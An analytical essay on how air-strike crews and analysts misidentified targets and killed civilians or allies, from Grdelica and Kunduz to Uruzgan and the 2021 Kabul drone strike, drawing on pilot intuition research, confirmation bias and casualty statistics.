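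A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee calls the bombs laser-guided, but John Hamre, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, described the weapon as electro-optically guided, meaning it steered by a camera image. Hamre's description fits the account of General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, who said the pilot launched from many miles away and watched the bridge on a screen about five inches across. Clark said the pilot was staring at his aimpoint when the train flashed into the picture with less than a second to go.

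Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the committee a technical report, disputed the speed of the video that NATO had shown to the press. If he was right, the operator had considerably longer to react, though still less than seven or eight seconds by the committee's account. The committee also reported that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train became visible only while the bomb was in flight. It therefore disagreed with Wenz and concluded that the operator had probably not aimed at the train.

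Clark's timing left too little time for a person or a machine to save the passengers by steering the bomb away. Wenz's might just have left the bomb room to turn away if it manoeuvred as well as the one in the calculation and the operator recognised the train almost as soon as it appeared. The committee considered even seven or eight seconds very short for someone in a fast aircraft who was probably doing several things at once. It found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb.

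A program that searched the whole picture instead of focusing on one point might have detected the train sooner than the operator did. But there was an easier way to avoid the collision long before the launch. Giugni (2024) asks students what could have prevented the deaths in *Grdelica train bombing*, an Australian teaching case on the law of war. One answer is to find out when trains use the line, or to watch the track on both sides of the bridge before releasing a weapon.

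The second bomb is harder to excuse. The operator saw that the bridge was still standing and, in Clark's words, "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". The aircraft circled back, and the operator aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached. The train had slid forward after the first hit, and the second bomb struck parts of it.

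The dimensions make what Clark called "an uncanny accident" look less surprising. Wenz estimated that the bridge was 50 metres long. Five ordinary passenger carriages would be at least that long and probably twice as long, so no point on the bridge was a safe distance from the train. The crew also had time to think, because the aircraft had to turn around before it could attack again, and aborting required only that somebody set the unfinished task aside.

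The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack involved an element of recklessness, but all recommended that the prosecutor not investigate. They applied a threshold for criminal inquiries, which is much lower than the standard one would want from a pilot or a machine replacing one.

### The fuel tankers at Kunduz

A decade later, an American crew in Afghanistan had more than half an hour to think and expressed doubts over the radio. On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents got people from nearby villages to draw off fuel to make the trucks light enough to move. This chronology comes from a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, presented as a teaching case in Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*.

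Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, watched video of the events from a B-1 bomber's camera. An informant told his staff by telephone that only insurgents were at the river. The B-1 ran low on fuel and left. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared "troops in contact", although no German soldiers were exchanging fire. Two American F-15E jets arrived ten minutes later, and at 1.49 a.m. they dropped two 500-pound bombs on the tankers.

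In between, the crew repeatedly questioned the attack. *New Allegations Against Officer Who Ordered Kunduz Air Strike* (Demmer, Kurbjuweit and colleagues, 2009) reported that the pilots asked whether there was an "imminent threat" and that Klein's controller replied "confirmed". *Kunduz Trial* (Diehl and Gebauer, 2013) reported that one pilot asked him to confirm it "one last time". The Local, a news site, reported extracts from NATO's investigation, which found that the crew had recommended a show of force five times, meaning a low, loud pass to frighten people away. The controller refused and wanted the target attacked at once.

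The crew's squadron commander told the investigators that the crew had also refused the controller's request for six bombs because they considered two enough. German prosecutors, however, found that the pilots had recommended heavier bombs and that Klein had chosen the smallest available, with delayed fuses. Both accounts may be true, because one concerns the number of bombs and the other their size. Together, they make it difficult to describe the pilots as cautious and Klein as reckless.

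Klein told a parliamentary inquiry that he had already turned down two air attacks that night (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll*, 2010). He decided against bombing a wrecked German truck because people lived nearby. Soon after midnight he also refused to let the B-1 attack the tankers because he didn't yet know enough, and he dismissed its crew's proposal to use eight 500-pound bombs as absurd. He had reason to fear the tankers, because a tanker bomb in Kandahar had killed 39 people ten days earlier and most of his own troops were hours away after a day of heavy fighting.

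Klein changed his mind largely because of the informant. An intelligence officer spoke to this man at least seven times through an interpreter, and each time the informant said no civilians were present. Klein trusted him because his descriptions of the vehicles and their movements matched the video almost perfectly. But the match showed only that the informant could see the sandbank. It didn't support his claim about who the people were, which the video couldn't confirm. Seven calls to the same person also gave Klein much weaker evidence than seven independent reports would have.

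When the crew asked about the threat, the answer therefore depended on the belief they were trying to check. The pilots couldn't tell for themselves, because Taliban fighters and villagers wore the same clothes. The low pass they proposed would have given them new information. Villagers would probably have run, and the tankers would still have been stuck in the river. Prosecutors later argued that a warning could have defeated the attack's other purpose, which was to kill the Taliban fighters. That would have been a real loss, but a far smaller one than failing soldiers who are about to be overrun, which is the situation "troops in contact" suggests to a pilot.

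Klein testified that he couldn't follow the radio conversation because it was full of abbreviations and his controller spoke with a strong American accent, and that monitoring it wasn't his job. He may have been only partly aware of some of the crew's doubts. But according to the court's chronology, he refused the low passes himself, so he knew of at least that suggestion.

The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12 and 8. Although the strike has been studied a great deal, there is no agreement on whether it was a wrongful release. German prosecutors closed their case against Klein. They accepted that he had expected no civilian casualties, and argued that even several dozen civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to the expected advantage. If they were right about proportionality, the attack would have been lawful on that count even if Klein had known about the villagers.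 Germany's defence minister, however, admitted that the strike had been militarily inappropriate. The European Court ruled only on whether Germany had investigated properly, and found that it had.

### Attacks that did not happen

Crews sometimes refuse requests to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* (2010) describes an F-16 pilot, Captain Roberto Flammia, who saw men with backpacks running along a streambed toward an American position at night. The controller asked him to strafe them, but Flammia declined because the men merely looked suspicious. On another night, a ground commander requested a bomb on three men running away from an American position. Colonel James Beissner thought they were too close to houses, and he did not drop the bomb when neither he nor the people on the ground could identify them.

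Both men may have saved innocent lives, but they may also have let insurgents go who later attacked someone. The article doesn't identify the runners, and quite possibly nobody ever found out who they were.

A halt in the middle of an attack leaves better evidence, because some weapons have already landed. Two days after the Grdelica strike, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica, in Kosovo, for more than an hour and a half, believing they were military. Refugees were travelling in the column, and about 70 to 75 people died. At around 1 p.m. somebody ordered the crews to stop until they had verified the target. The order presumably spared people further down the road, though nobody knows how many.

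The ICTY committee credited NATO with suspending the attack as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present, but its own chronology suggests a delay. At about 12.40 somebody pointed out that Serb forces didn't usually travel in convoys of that size, and the order to stop came about 20 minutes later. An F-16 dropped three more bombs sometime between 12.35 and 12.45. The participants may have taken the remark at first as a puzzle about Serb tactics, and only later as a sign that they were bombing the wrong people.

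Klein's two refusals are on public record only because a parliamentary inquiry examined the attack he did approve. Aborts probably often become known this way, because nobody has a reason to investigate when an aircraft returns without dropping its bombs.

When the military does record a decision not to release a weapon, it can mistake a lack of enemy action for success. The U.S. Air Force's *Sept. 16 airpower summary* (2009) describes F-15Es that made a low pass with flares near Kunduz to deter a sniper, less than two weeks after the tanker strike. The Air Force considered the pass successful because no enemy action followed, but the sniper may have fled or may not have been there that day.

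Overall statistics don't help much either. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American aircraft released weapons on 5.6% of close air support missions in Afghanistan in June 2009, just over 11% in August and less than 1% in October. General Stanley McChrystal had tightened the rules on air strikes in July. But most of the missions without a release weren't aborts, because the aircraft were watching a road or escorting a patrol and had no strike planned. The October figure is also suspicious. The same article gives its highest monthly total of munitions released, 660, for October, and if the 1% is right, about 25 missions at most released all of them.

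Because an aborted attack has no outcome to check, good judgment is hard to distinguish from reluctance. Two crews might each have 100 proposed attacks, of which 20 would be wrongful because of civilians, and each abort 20. The first crew has excellent intuition, and 15 of its aborts are correct. The second aborts at random, so about four are. Their records of aborted attacks look identical, since no weapons were released and nobody was hurt. But among the 80 attacks each crew carried out, the first made five wrongful releases and the second about 16. Somebody would have to count the civilian dead after every strike to find out which crew is better.

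That seldom happens. The magazine notes that strikes harming civilians in Afghanistan often took place in remote areas, and that families buried the dead quickly. At Kunduz, investigators had video, a known location and intense political interest, yet their totals differed widely. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians. The United Nations mission listed 109 dead. German prosecutors thought the attack had probably killed or injured about 50 people. The German government paid compensation to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people.

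If the aircraft has enough fuel and no more urgent call, a crew that aborts could learn more by staying to watch the house and recording who comes out. Over many flights, these records would provide at least some of the missing evidence for judging pilots and training software.

### What a gut feeling is

Pilots who call off an attack because it "felt wrong" may be unable to say why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed an influential account of where such feelings come from. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare at least two options, but the commanders said that most of the time they had compared none and had simply seen what to do.

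Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person recognises a situation as an example of a familiar type. They then know which cues to watch, what goal is sensible, what to expect next and what response is usual. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that response and look for ways it might fail. They act if it seems workable, and otherwise adjust it or move on to the next response that comes to mind. They settle for the first workable option and don't search for the best.

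In this model, a person feels that something is wrong when events don't match what they expect. A pilot expects a machine-gun crew under air attack to scatter or take cover. If the figures on the screen instead walk slowly in a line, two small ones holding the hands of larger ones, the pilot may sense the mismatch before being able to put it into words. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had similarly argued that intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue brings up information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

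One of Klein's best-known cases concerns a decision to fire. In February 1991 Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact heading from the coast of Kuwait toward the allied fleet. It looked the same size and moved at about the same speed as the American attack aircraft that had been flying home by that route. Riley was convinced almost at once that it was a missile, and his ship shot it down. It was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. He thought he had noticed it accelerating, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's explanation was that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it first appeared on the radar further from the coast than Riley was used to.

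If that is right, Riley had a real reason that he couldn't state correctly. Software can measure a cue such as "first appears too far from the coast" once somebody has worked out that it is the cue. A pilot's inability to explain a feeling therefore doesn't show that the feeling depends on anything a machine couldn't measure. However, the case doesn't show how often such feelings are correct. People retell the story because Riley was right. If a similar conviction had brought down an American aircraft, the literature would describe it as a blunder.

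### When to trust it

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in confident judgment, while Klein had studied experts who made good decisions quickly. They wrote a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

Kahneman and Klein held that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for visible cues to indicate what is happening or what will happen next. Luck can still play a part, as it does in poker, where some hands reliably win more often than others. The expert must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. On this view, a fire commander or an experienced nurse can develop trustworthy intuition, but someone who picks shares or predicts distant political events cannot. Kahneman and Klein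 added that strong confidence does not prove that either condition holds.

Parts of close air support pass both tests easily. A pilot learns within a minute whether a bomb hit its aimpoint, and the physics of a falling bomb is the same every day. Years on training ranges should therefore teach a crew to sense reliably when an attack run is lined up badly or the controller has read out an implausible elevation. Crews also get feedback during target correlation, since the controller can usually tell them at once when they are looking at the wrong road.

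Recognising civilians is a different skill, and the environment is much less regular. Carrying a rifle, digging beside a road or running from an explosion may mean different things in neighbouring valleys. The enemy also has a reason to make any cue that pilots use less reliable. Colonel Klein told the Bundestag inquiry that the insurgents around Kunduz wore no uniforms, usually hid their weapons and used the population as cover. Some useful regularities remain. Children are smaller than adults, markets open at predictable hours, and residents tend to leave a street before an ambush.

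Poor feedback is the greater weakness. A crew that kills villagers may be told that it killed insurgents, and then becomes more confident in whatever cue misled it. The day after the Kunduz strike, the official account in CENTCOM's *McChrystal promises full accounting of Kunduz strike* (2009) was still that NATO soldiers had established beforehand that no civilians were there, although it acknowledged that others now disputed this. If journalists and politicians had not pressed the question, the crew might never have heard otherwise. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who believed he could tell by touch which patients would develop typhoid. He was usually right because he felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

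Training can partly make up for the lack of prompt, clear feedback in combat. An instructor can put actors with rifles and actors with shopping bags in a mock village, and tell each crew afterwards who was who. But the crew learns the regularities that the instructor built into the village, which may not be those of the next war. Software trained on the same exercises would have the same limitation. Software trained on combat video would need someone to label the people in it correctly, which requires information that is seldom available from combat.

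Some of what pilots feel in the cockpit is unrelated to the target. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Gosnell, an F-16 squadron commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots can hear the fear in a young soldier's voice on the radio, and that it sometimes leads them to skip a step or two before using force. The fear is good evidence that the soldier is in danger, which should affect how much delay a pilot accepts, but it isn't evidence about who is inside the house. A pilot who feels a strong urge to act may not be able to separate the soldier's danger from the question of who would be hit.

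This pressure is greatest in the strikes that seem to kill the most civilians. In a 2008 report quoted by the magazine, Human Rights Watch found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians, and that heavy civilian losses almost always came from rapid strikes, often in support of troops under attack. Haste is a plausible cause, but planners can also choose a time and place with few civilians around, while an ambush may begin in the middle of a village.

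A crew's unease can still be worth acting on even if it fails the two conditions and is usually mistaken. Suppose that 5% of proposed attacks are ones the facts would require the crew to abort. Suppose also that a pilot feels uneasy in 60% of those and in 20% of the justified ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attack is wrong, given that the pilot feels uneasy, is:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.14

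The pilot's unease is a false alarm about 86% of the time, but the remaining 14% risk of a wrongful release is above the 10% threshold for holding fire when a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful abort. If troops are in such danger that a wrongful release is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%, and the same unease no longer justifies an abort. The absence of unease lowers the risk only from 5% to about 2.6%, so a pilot who feels fine about an attack still needs the ordinary checks.

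### Orange panels near Basra

Unease helps only if it changes what the crew does. On 28 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two American A-10 attack jets came upon a column of British armoured vehicles north of Basra. The vehicles carried bright orange panels, which coalition forces used to identify themselves to their own aircraft. In 2007, the British newspaper *The Sun* published a cockpit recording of the pilots' conversation.

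The pilots saw the orange panels, and one of them mentioned the colour early on and asked whether any friendly forces were in the area. A ground controller replied that they were well clear of friendlies, which was wrong for the vehicles they were looking at. The orange still bothered them, and they brought it up again. They then decided that the vehicles were rocket launchers and the orange objects on top were rockets, which fitted what they had heard. They also remarked that they would soon have to head home. One of the jets strafed the column twice, killing Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounding several other soldiers. Shortly afterwards, a controller told them to abort because they might have attacked their own side.

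Up to a point, the pilots did what the recognition-primed model describes. They had an expectation, noticed something that didn't fit and looked for a better account of the scene. They then kept the expectation and reinterpreted the evidence as "orange rockets", which made the parts of their story agree. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies here, because a story whose parts all agree can feel convincing.

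A rough calculation shows how much the orange panels should have mattered. Suppose the controller's assurance had left only a 2% chance that the vehicles were friendly. Suppose also that almost every coalition column displayed orange panels, and that one Iraqi column in 50 carried something that looked like them from the air. After seeing orange, the pilots should have put the chance that the vehicles were friendly at about one in two. Even if one Iraqi column in ten carried something similar, the chance would still have been about one in six. Nobody in the recording described these vehicles attacking coalition troops, so taking a few more minutes to ask British headquarters about the column would have done little harm.

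At the inquest in 2007, the coroner ruled that Hull's killing was unlawful. Both pilots had noticed the orange on the vehicles, which should have stopped the attack, so a sharper camera might not have prevented the error. Hull would have survived if a pilot or a program had followed a fixed rule to hold fire on any vehicle showing orange until someone had identified it by other means. But somebody would have had to write that rule beforehand, and a program built only to find rocket launchers might have ignored the colour.

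## How people misidentify targets

The A-10 pilots near Basra hit the vehicles they aimed at, but the vehicles were British. In a footnote to their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most collateral damage incidents to this kind of misidentification, without giving figures.

A perfect estimate of blast and fragments can't prevent such an incident. The estimate covers people around the target, and unless the target also serves civilians, it treats everyone inside as the enemy. Let C be the number of bystanders the attack is likely to harm, q the probability that the target is the wrong one, and N the number of civilians in it if so. If the weapon kills or injures everyone in the target, the expected number of civilian casualties is:

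C + q × N

If an aircraft strikes three vehicles carrying 30 people along an empty road, the formal estimate of civilian casualties is zero because there are no bystanders. But if there is a 10% chance that the passengers are civilians, the expected number of civilian casualties is three. A better model of the warhead would improve the formal estimate, but it would not account for the chance that the passengers were misidentified.

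The instruction requires positive identification when planners develop the target and again before the attack. The methods it lists include visual recognition, electronic systems that distinguish friend from foe, and biometric devices. Most of these are of little use for identifying unknown people in a pickup truck, so the crew has to judge from what the passengers seem to be doing.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan, February 2010

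At 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called on fighters to gather for an attack. An AC-130 gunship was soon tracking vehicles a few kilometres to the north, heading toward Khod.

The public record of what followed is unusually full. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation file runs to about 2,000 pages, and *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) published the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations. At 4.55 a.m., a minute after the gunship reported the vehicles, the ground team's controller called them "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage". *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) points out that the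 only link between the vehicles and the intercepted messages was that both were in the same area.

The gunship's crew couldn't see any weapons, so the controller asked a Predator drone crew in Nevada to look for some. On the infrared picture, the passengers had cold spots on their chests. The drone's pilot said that insurgents had started wrapping weapons in their clothes to hide them. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the drone crew took that as a sign that they were Taliban, although most Afghan civilians pray at dawn too. The crew eventually counted three rifles, and video analysts in Florida agreed, but nobody found any weapons in the wreckage.

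The analysts worked in pairs, one watching the screen while the other typed, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. They sent their conclusions to the Predator crew by text chat. A civilian contractor oversaw the analysts, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported, and she had no direct line to the controller. He therefore learned of the analysts' doubts only if the crew passed them on. The geographer Derek Gregory compared the chat messages with the radio calls in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

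| Time | What the analysts reported | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5.36 to 5.38 a.m. | One child, then two, near one of the vehicles | "Two possible children" |
| 5.40 to 5.41 a.m. | A man helping a child into a vehicle | Potential use of human shields, after the crew saw what looked like a scuffle |
| 7.10 a.m. | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
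| 7.38 to 7.40 a.m. | Two children, later revised to one adolescent | Two possible children, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, which implied that the child was armed. The analysts accepted the change to "adolescent" and confirmed rifles that didn't exist, so they were not a fully independent check either.

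By then the vehicles were driving away from Khod. Two F-15E jets had flown noisily over them shortly before 7 a.m., and the vehicles had turned west. The Predator pilot told the controller that his crew couldn't yet say whether the vehicles were moving round the troops' flank or leaving. But he didn't pass on the analysts' firmer view, and over the next hour the crew looked for any road that might bring the vehicles back. When investigators later asked the controller what the passengers could have done to avoid the attack, he said they could have travelled north.

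Other people had better grounds for stopping the attack. In the headquarters at Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, saw no hostile act or intent in the video and recommended a show of force. The staff agreed to send Apache helicopters to halt and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know about this plan. To call him, headquarters had to send a chat message to the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he had reported his decision to attack, but investigators found no record of the message.

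Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer at Bagram, wanted a strike. He saw empty roads with no villages nearby and expected no significant collateral damage. He was right about the surroundings, but the civilians were in the vehicles. He also believed the vehicles were approaching Khod, although an icon on the video in front of him showed them heading southwest.

Two Kiowa helicopters carried out the attack. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter base as an emergency call for "troops in contact". Soon after take-off, the lieutenant leading the helicopters said his task involved two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban closing in on the troops. The Predator crew had seen no heavy weapons. According to an account quoted in a blog post, *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (Dead Wild Roses, 2015), the helicopter crews later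 heard that there were 21 men of military age and three weapons, but heard nothing about adolescents or children.

At 8.46 a.m. the helicopters opened fire and destroyed all three vehicles. One crew stopped shooting when it noticed brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Observers reported women within six minutes and children within 25. Holder identifies the passengers as Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, who were travelling together in the dark for safety.

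The official announcement, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. McHale blamed the Predator crew for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was not hostile, and the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the analysis he needed. He didn't find that anyone had broken the law of war or the rules of engagement.

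### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

Everyone in Uruzgan was looking at the same vehicles but disagreed about who was in them. The people on the ground and in the aircraft in Kunduz meant different buildings. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes an operation on 3 October 2015 in support of an Afghan force that planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters it believed the Taliban held. An AC-130 gunship instead fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

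General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, described the events to reporters that November. The gunship had taken off early for a different emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of sites it must not strike. An electronic fault then stopped it from sending video, so nobody elsewhere could see which building the crew was watching. Over Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where the aircraft's targeting system was less accurate.

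The controller passed the correct coordinates for the headquarters, but from that distance they led the crew's sensors to an open field more than 300 metres away. The crew knew a field couldn't be the target, so they used the controller's verbal description, a large building near a field. The closest large building was the hospital, which roughly matched that description. The ground commander couldn't see either building from his position, so he couldn't correct the mistake by looking.

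Several signs contradicted the crew's choice of building. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led to the right building, but the crew still relied on the description. It saw no hostile activity at the hospital. A minute before opening fire, it sent its headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. The headquarters had the hospital's coordinates on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that they matched. Campbell said staff at Bagram believed the troops needed immediate protection.

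The gunship's crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes. It then fired 211 rounds over half an hour and killed 42 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. MSF telephoned the American military 12 minutes after the firing began. The headquarters and the ground commander took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

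The gunship's weapons were exempt from collateral damage estimation. Even a perfect estimate would not have helped, because analysts would have calculated it for the intended target, the intelligence headquarters several hundred metres from the hospital.

### A white car in Kabul, August 2021

In the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, the crew and analysts had the same kind of evidence as in close air support, live video from high above, and they feared for American troops a few kilometres away. The strike was not close air support, because no friendly unit was fighting near the target and no controller with such a unit directed the aircraft. The crew and analysts had hours to study the target without a firefight around it, so the noise and haste of a ground battle can't explain the error.

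In August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces then received warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, one such car stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, and a drone followed it for about eight hours. The analysts watched the driver make further stops and men load containers. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home.

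White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the description was weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose the area had 1,000 of them, one carrying a bomb, and one innocent car in 100 stopped at a suspicious address that day. About ten innocent cars would then fit both clues, so a car that fit both would have only about a one in 11 chance of carrying the bomb. Common features can seem much more damning than they are once analysts have singled out one car.

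A U.S. strike in Afghanistan on August 29, 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led an investigation that interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Said told reporters that the video showed a child about two minutes before the strike, but that only someone deliberately looking for a child would have noticed. His team had a large advantage over the people watching live because it knew that children had died there.

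Said attributed the deaths to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He suggested analysts may have been too ready to accept information that fitted their existing view (The Washington Times, 2021). Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's organisation, called the findings "deeply disappointing" and asked how there could be a mistake if nobody had acted wrongly. Said's full report remains classified, so outsiders can't check which clues persuaded the people involved or who, if anyone, objected.

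### Why the mistaken beliefs survived

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits an existing belief, and to overlook, discount or reinterpret the rest. In Uruzgan, the Predator crew treated a visible rifle as proof of hostility and the absence of rifles as proof of concealment. The two observations can't both make hostility more likely. The probability of hostility before looking must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is, so if seeing rifles raises it, looking properly and seeing none must lower it.

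Suppose a crew puts the chance that a convoy is hostile at 60%. Suppose also that it would see rifles in 70% of hostile convoys and in 20% of civilian ones, since many Afghans own a rifle. If it sees rifles, the chance rises to 84%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 36%:

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36

If insurgents hide their weapons well, seeing no weapons is weaker evidence that people are civilians, but it is evidence that they are insurgents only if civilians are more likely than insurgents to carry weapons visibly. Seeing people pray should have barely changed the estimated probability that they were insurgents, because insurgents and ordinary villagers both pray.

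Watching someone for longer doesn't necessarily make identification more accurate. If each ordinary action has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 actions will. Crews and analysts who note only the suspicious ones will become surer that almost anyone they follow for long enough is a target. Before the Kabul strike, they had eight hours of video in which to notice such actions.

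Holder explains Uruzgan differently, arguing that the crew and the controller had settled on a strike at the start and then worked to satisfy the rules of engagement. They treated the lack of visible weapons and the presence of children as obstacles to a permissible strike rather than as reasons to ask whether they had the wrong people. The controller's early remark about getting "enough to engage" supports this reading. But it doesn't account for Kandahar, where Cowan used the same rules to argue against an attack. The rules seem to have reinforced the mistaken belief mainly among those who already held it.

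Descriptions also became more definite as they passed from one person to the next. "Two or three vehicles" became a "convoy", and a precautionary request for aircraft became a report of troops under fire. In Kunduz, the crew identified one building from a short description that might have fitted several. Some terms also implied hostility. Calling a vehicle "flanking" suggests a hostile purpose that "driving west" does not. McHale recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply that any man was an enemy.

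Warnings were harder to pass on. The analysts had to rely on a crew that disagreed with them to relay their doubts, and Cowan's objection never reached the ground commander. The rule that anyone may call an abort works only if those with doubts can reach someone who can stop the attack. In a US military file on a strike in Somalia, which The Intercept published as *Attachment 3-2*, a reviewer describes an analyst who felt pressure to produce a result quickly. The reviewer recommends reminding analysts before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed, and notes that anyone in the operations centre may speak up at any point. These instructions are sensible, but the file gives no evidence of how well they work.

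Danger to friendly troops made waiting riskier in all three cases. The commander at Khod feared that the Taliban were encircling him. He had reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Before the Strike, a Dire Situation* reported that a soldier in Kunduz told investigators the enemy had fired tens of thousands of rounds at his side and that it was "an absolute miracle" nobody had died.

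The Predator pilot mixed up the danger to the troops with the question of who was in the vehicles. He told McHale's team that reporting a possible flanking move was the "most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe. A former brigade commander on the team took "conservative" to mean holding fire. If a crew favors the threatening interpretation to protect the troops, and the commander then accepts a greater risk of killing civilians for the same reason, they count the danger to the troops twice.

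Fear may also have distorted judgments of distance and time. Cowan's staff measured 12.8 kilometres in a straight line between the vehicles and Khod. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar said 35 to 45, and one of the helicopter pilots said about three hours. To arrive within 20 minutes, the vehicles would have had to average at least 38 kilometres per hour on tracks where they had rarely exceeded 16, though they had recently sped up. The attack took place further away, at 15 kilometres according to one of McHale's investigators or 21 according to Holder. Software could have measured the distance and estimated the driving time much more consistently, but those estimates would not have helped identify the passengers.

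It is hard to say how much fatigue contributed. Campbell named it as a factor in Kunduz, where American troops had been in heavy fighting for several days. During the night in Uruzgan, the senior officers at Kandahar were asleep and a captain with three weeks in the post was running the operations centre. That was poor staffing, but it doesn't prove that fatigue made anyone misjudge the vehicles. Several of the errors also lasted through a change of shift.

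### Studies of many strikes

Case studies show how an error happened but not how common it is. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* includes a joint study, completed before July 2010, that used military data and interviews to look for recurring causes of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, later attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused there to misidentification. That figure includes casualties caused by ground forces, so it isn't an error rate for aircrew.

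In 2013 Lewis also compared crewed and remotely piloted aircraft, using classified records of strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. An engagement by a remotely piloted aircraft was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. This is strong evidence that more time to watch and physical safety are not enough to make a crew more accurate. However, the public summary doesn't give the number of incidents used to calculate the ratio, and the two kinds of aircraft may have attacked different targets in different circumstances.

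In 2010, coalition aircraft in Afghanistan released 5,102 weapons, of which remotely piloted aircraft released 278, or 5.4%, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. If the tenfold difference applied to each release, remotely piloted aircraft would account for about 36% of the incidents. But if one crewed release in 500 harmed civilians, the tenfold rate would mean only about six incidents among the 278 remote releases, and reclassifying two of them would change the ratio considerably.

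How strikes are classified matters because the error may not come from the aircraft that fires. In Uruzgan, the Predator never fired its missile, but McHale placed much of the blame on its crew. A count by firing aircraft would attribute the deaths to the two crewed helicopters.

The largest public review covers 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Azmat Khan of the New York Times published it in December 2021, after the newspaper obtained the assessments through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. Khan also visited nearly 100 strike sites and interviewed survivors. In the assessments, the military blamed misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

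These figures differ from the Joint Chiefs' "most" and Lewis's half, and the sources probably counted different causes. If a crew correctly identifies a house full of fighters but misses a family in the back room, one reviewer might call this misidentification and another a failure to detect civilians. The kind of war also matters, because a planned strike on a known headquarters allows more time for checking than a fight around a village. Khan's sites were not a random sample, because she could visit only places that were safe enough to reach and still had people who could describe what had happened.

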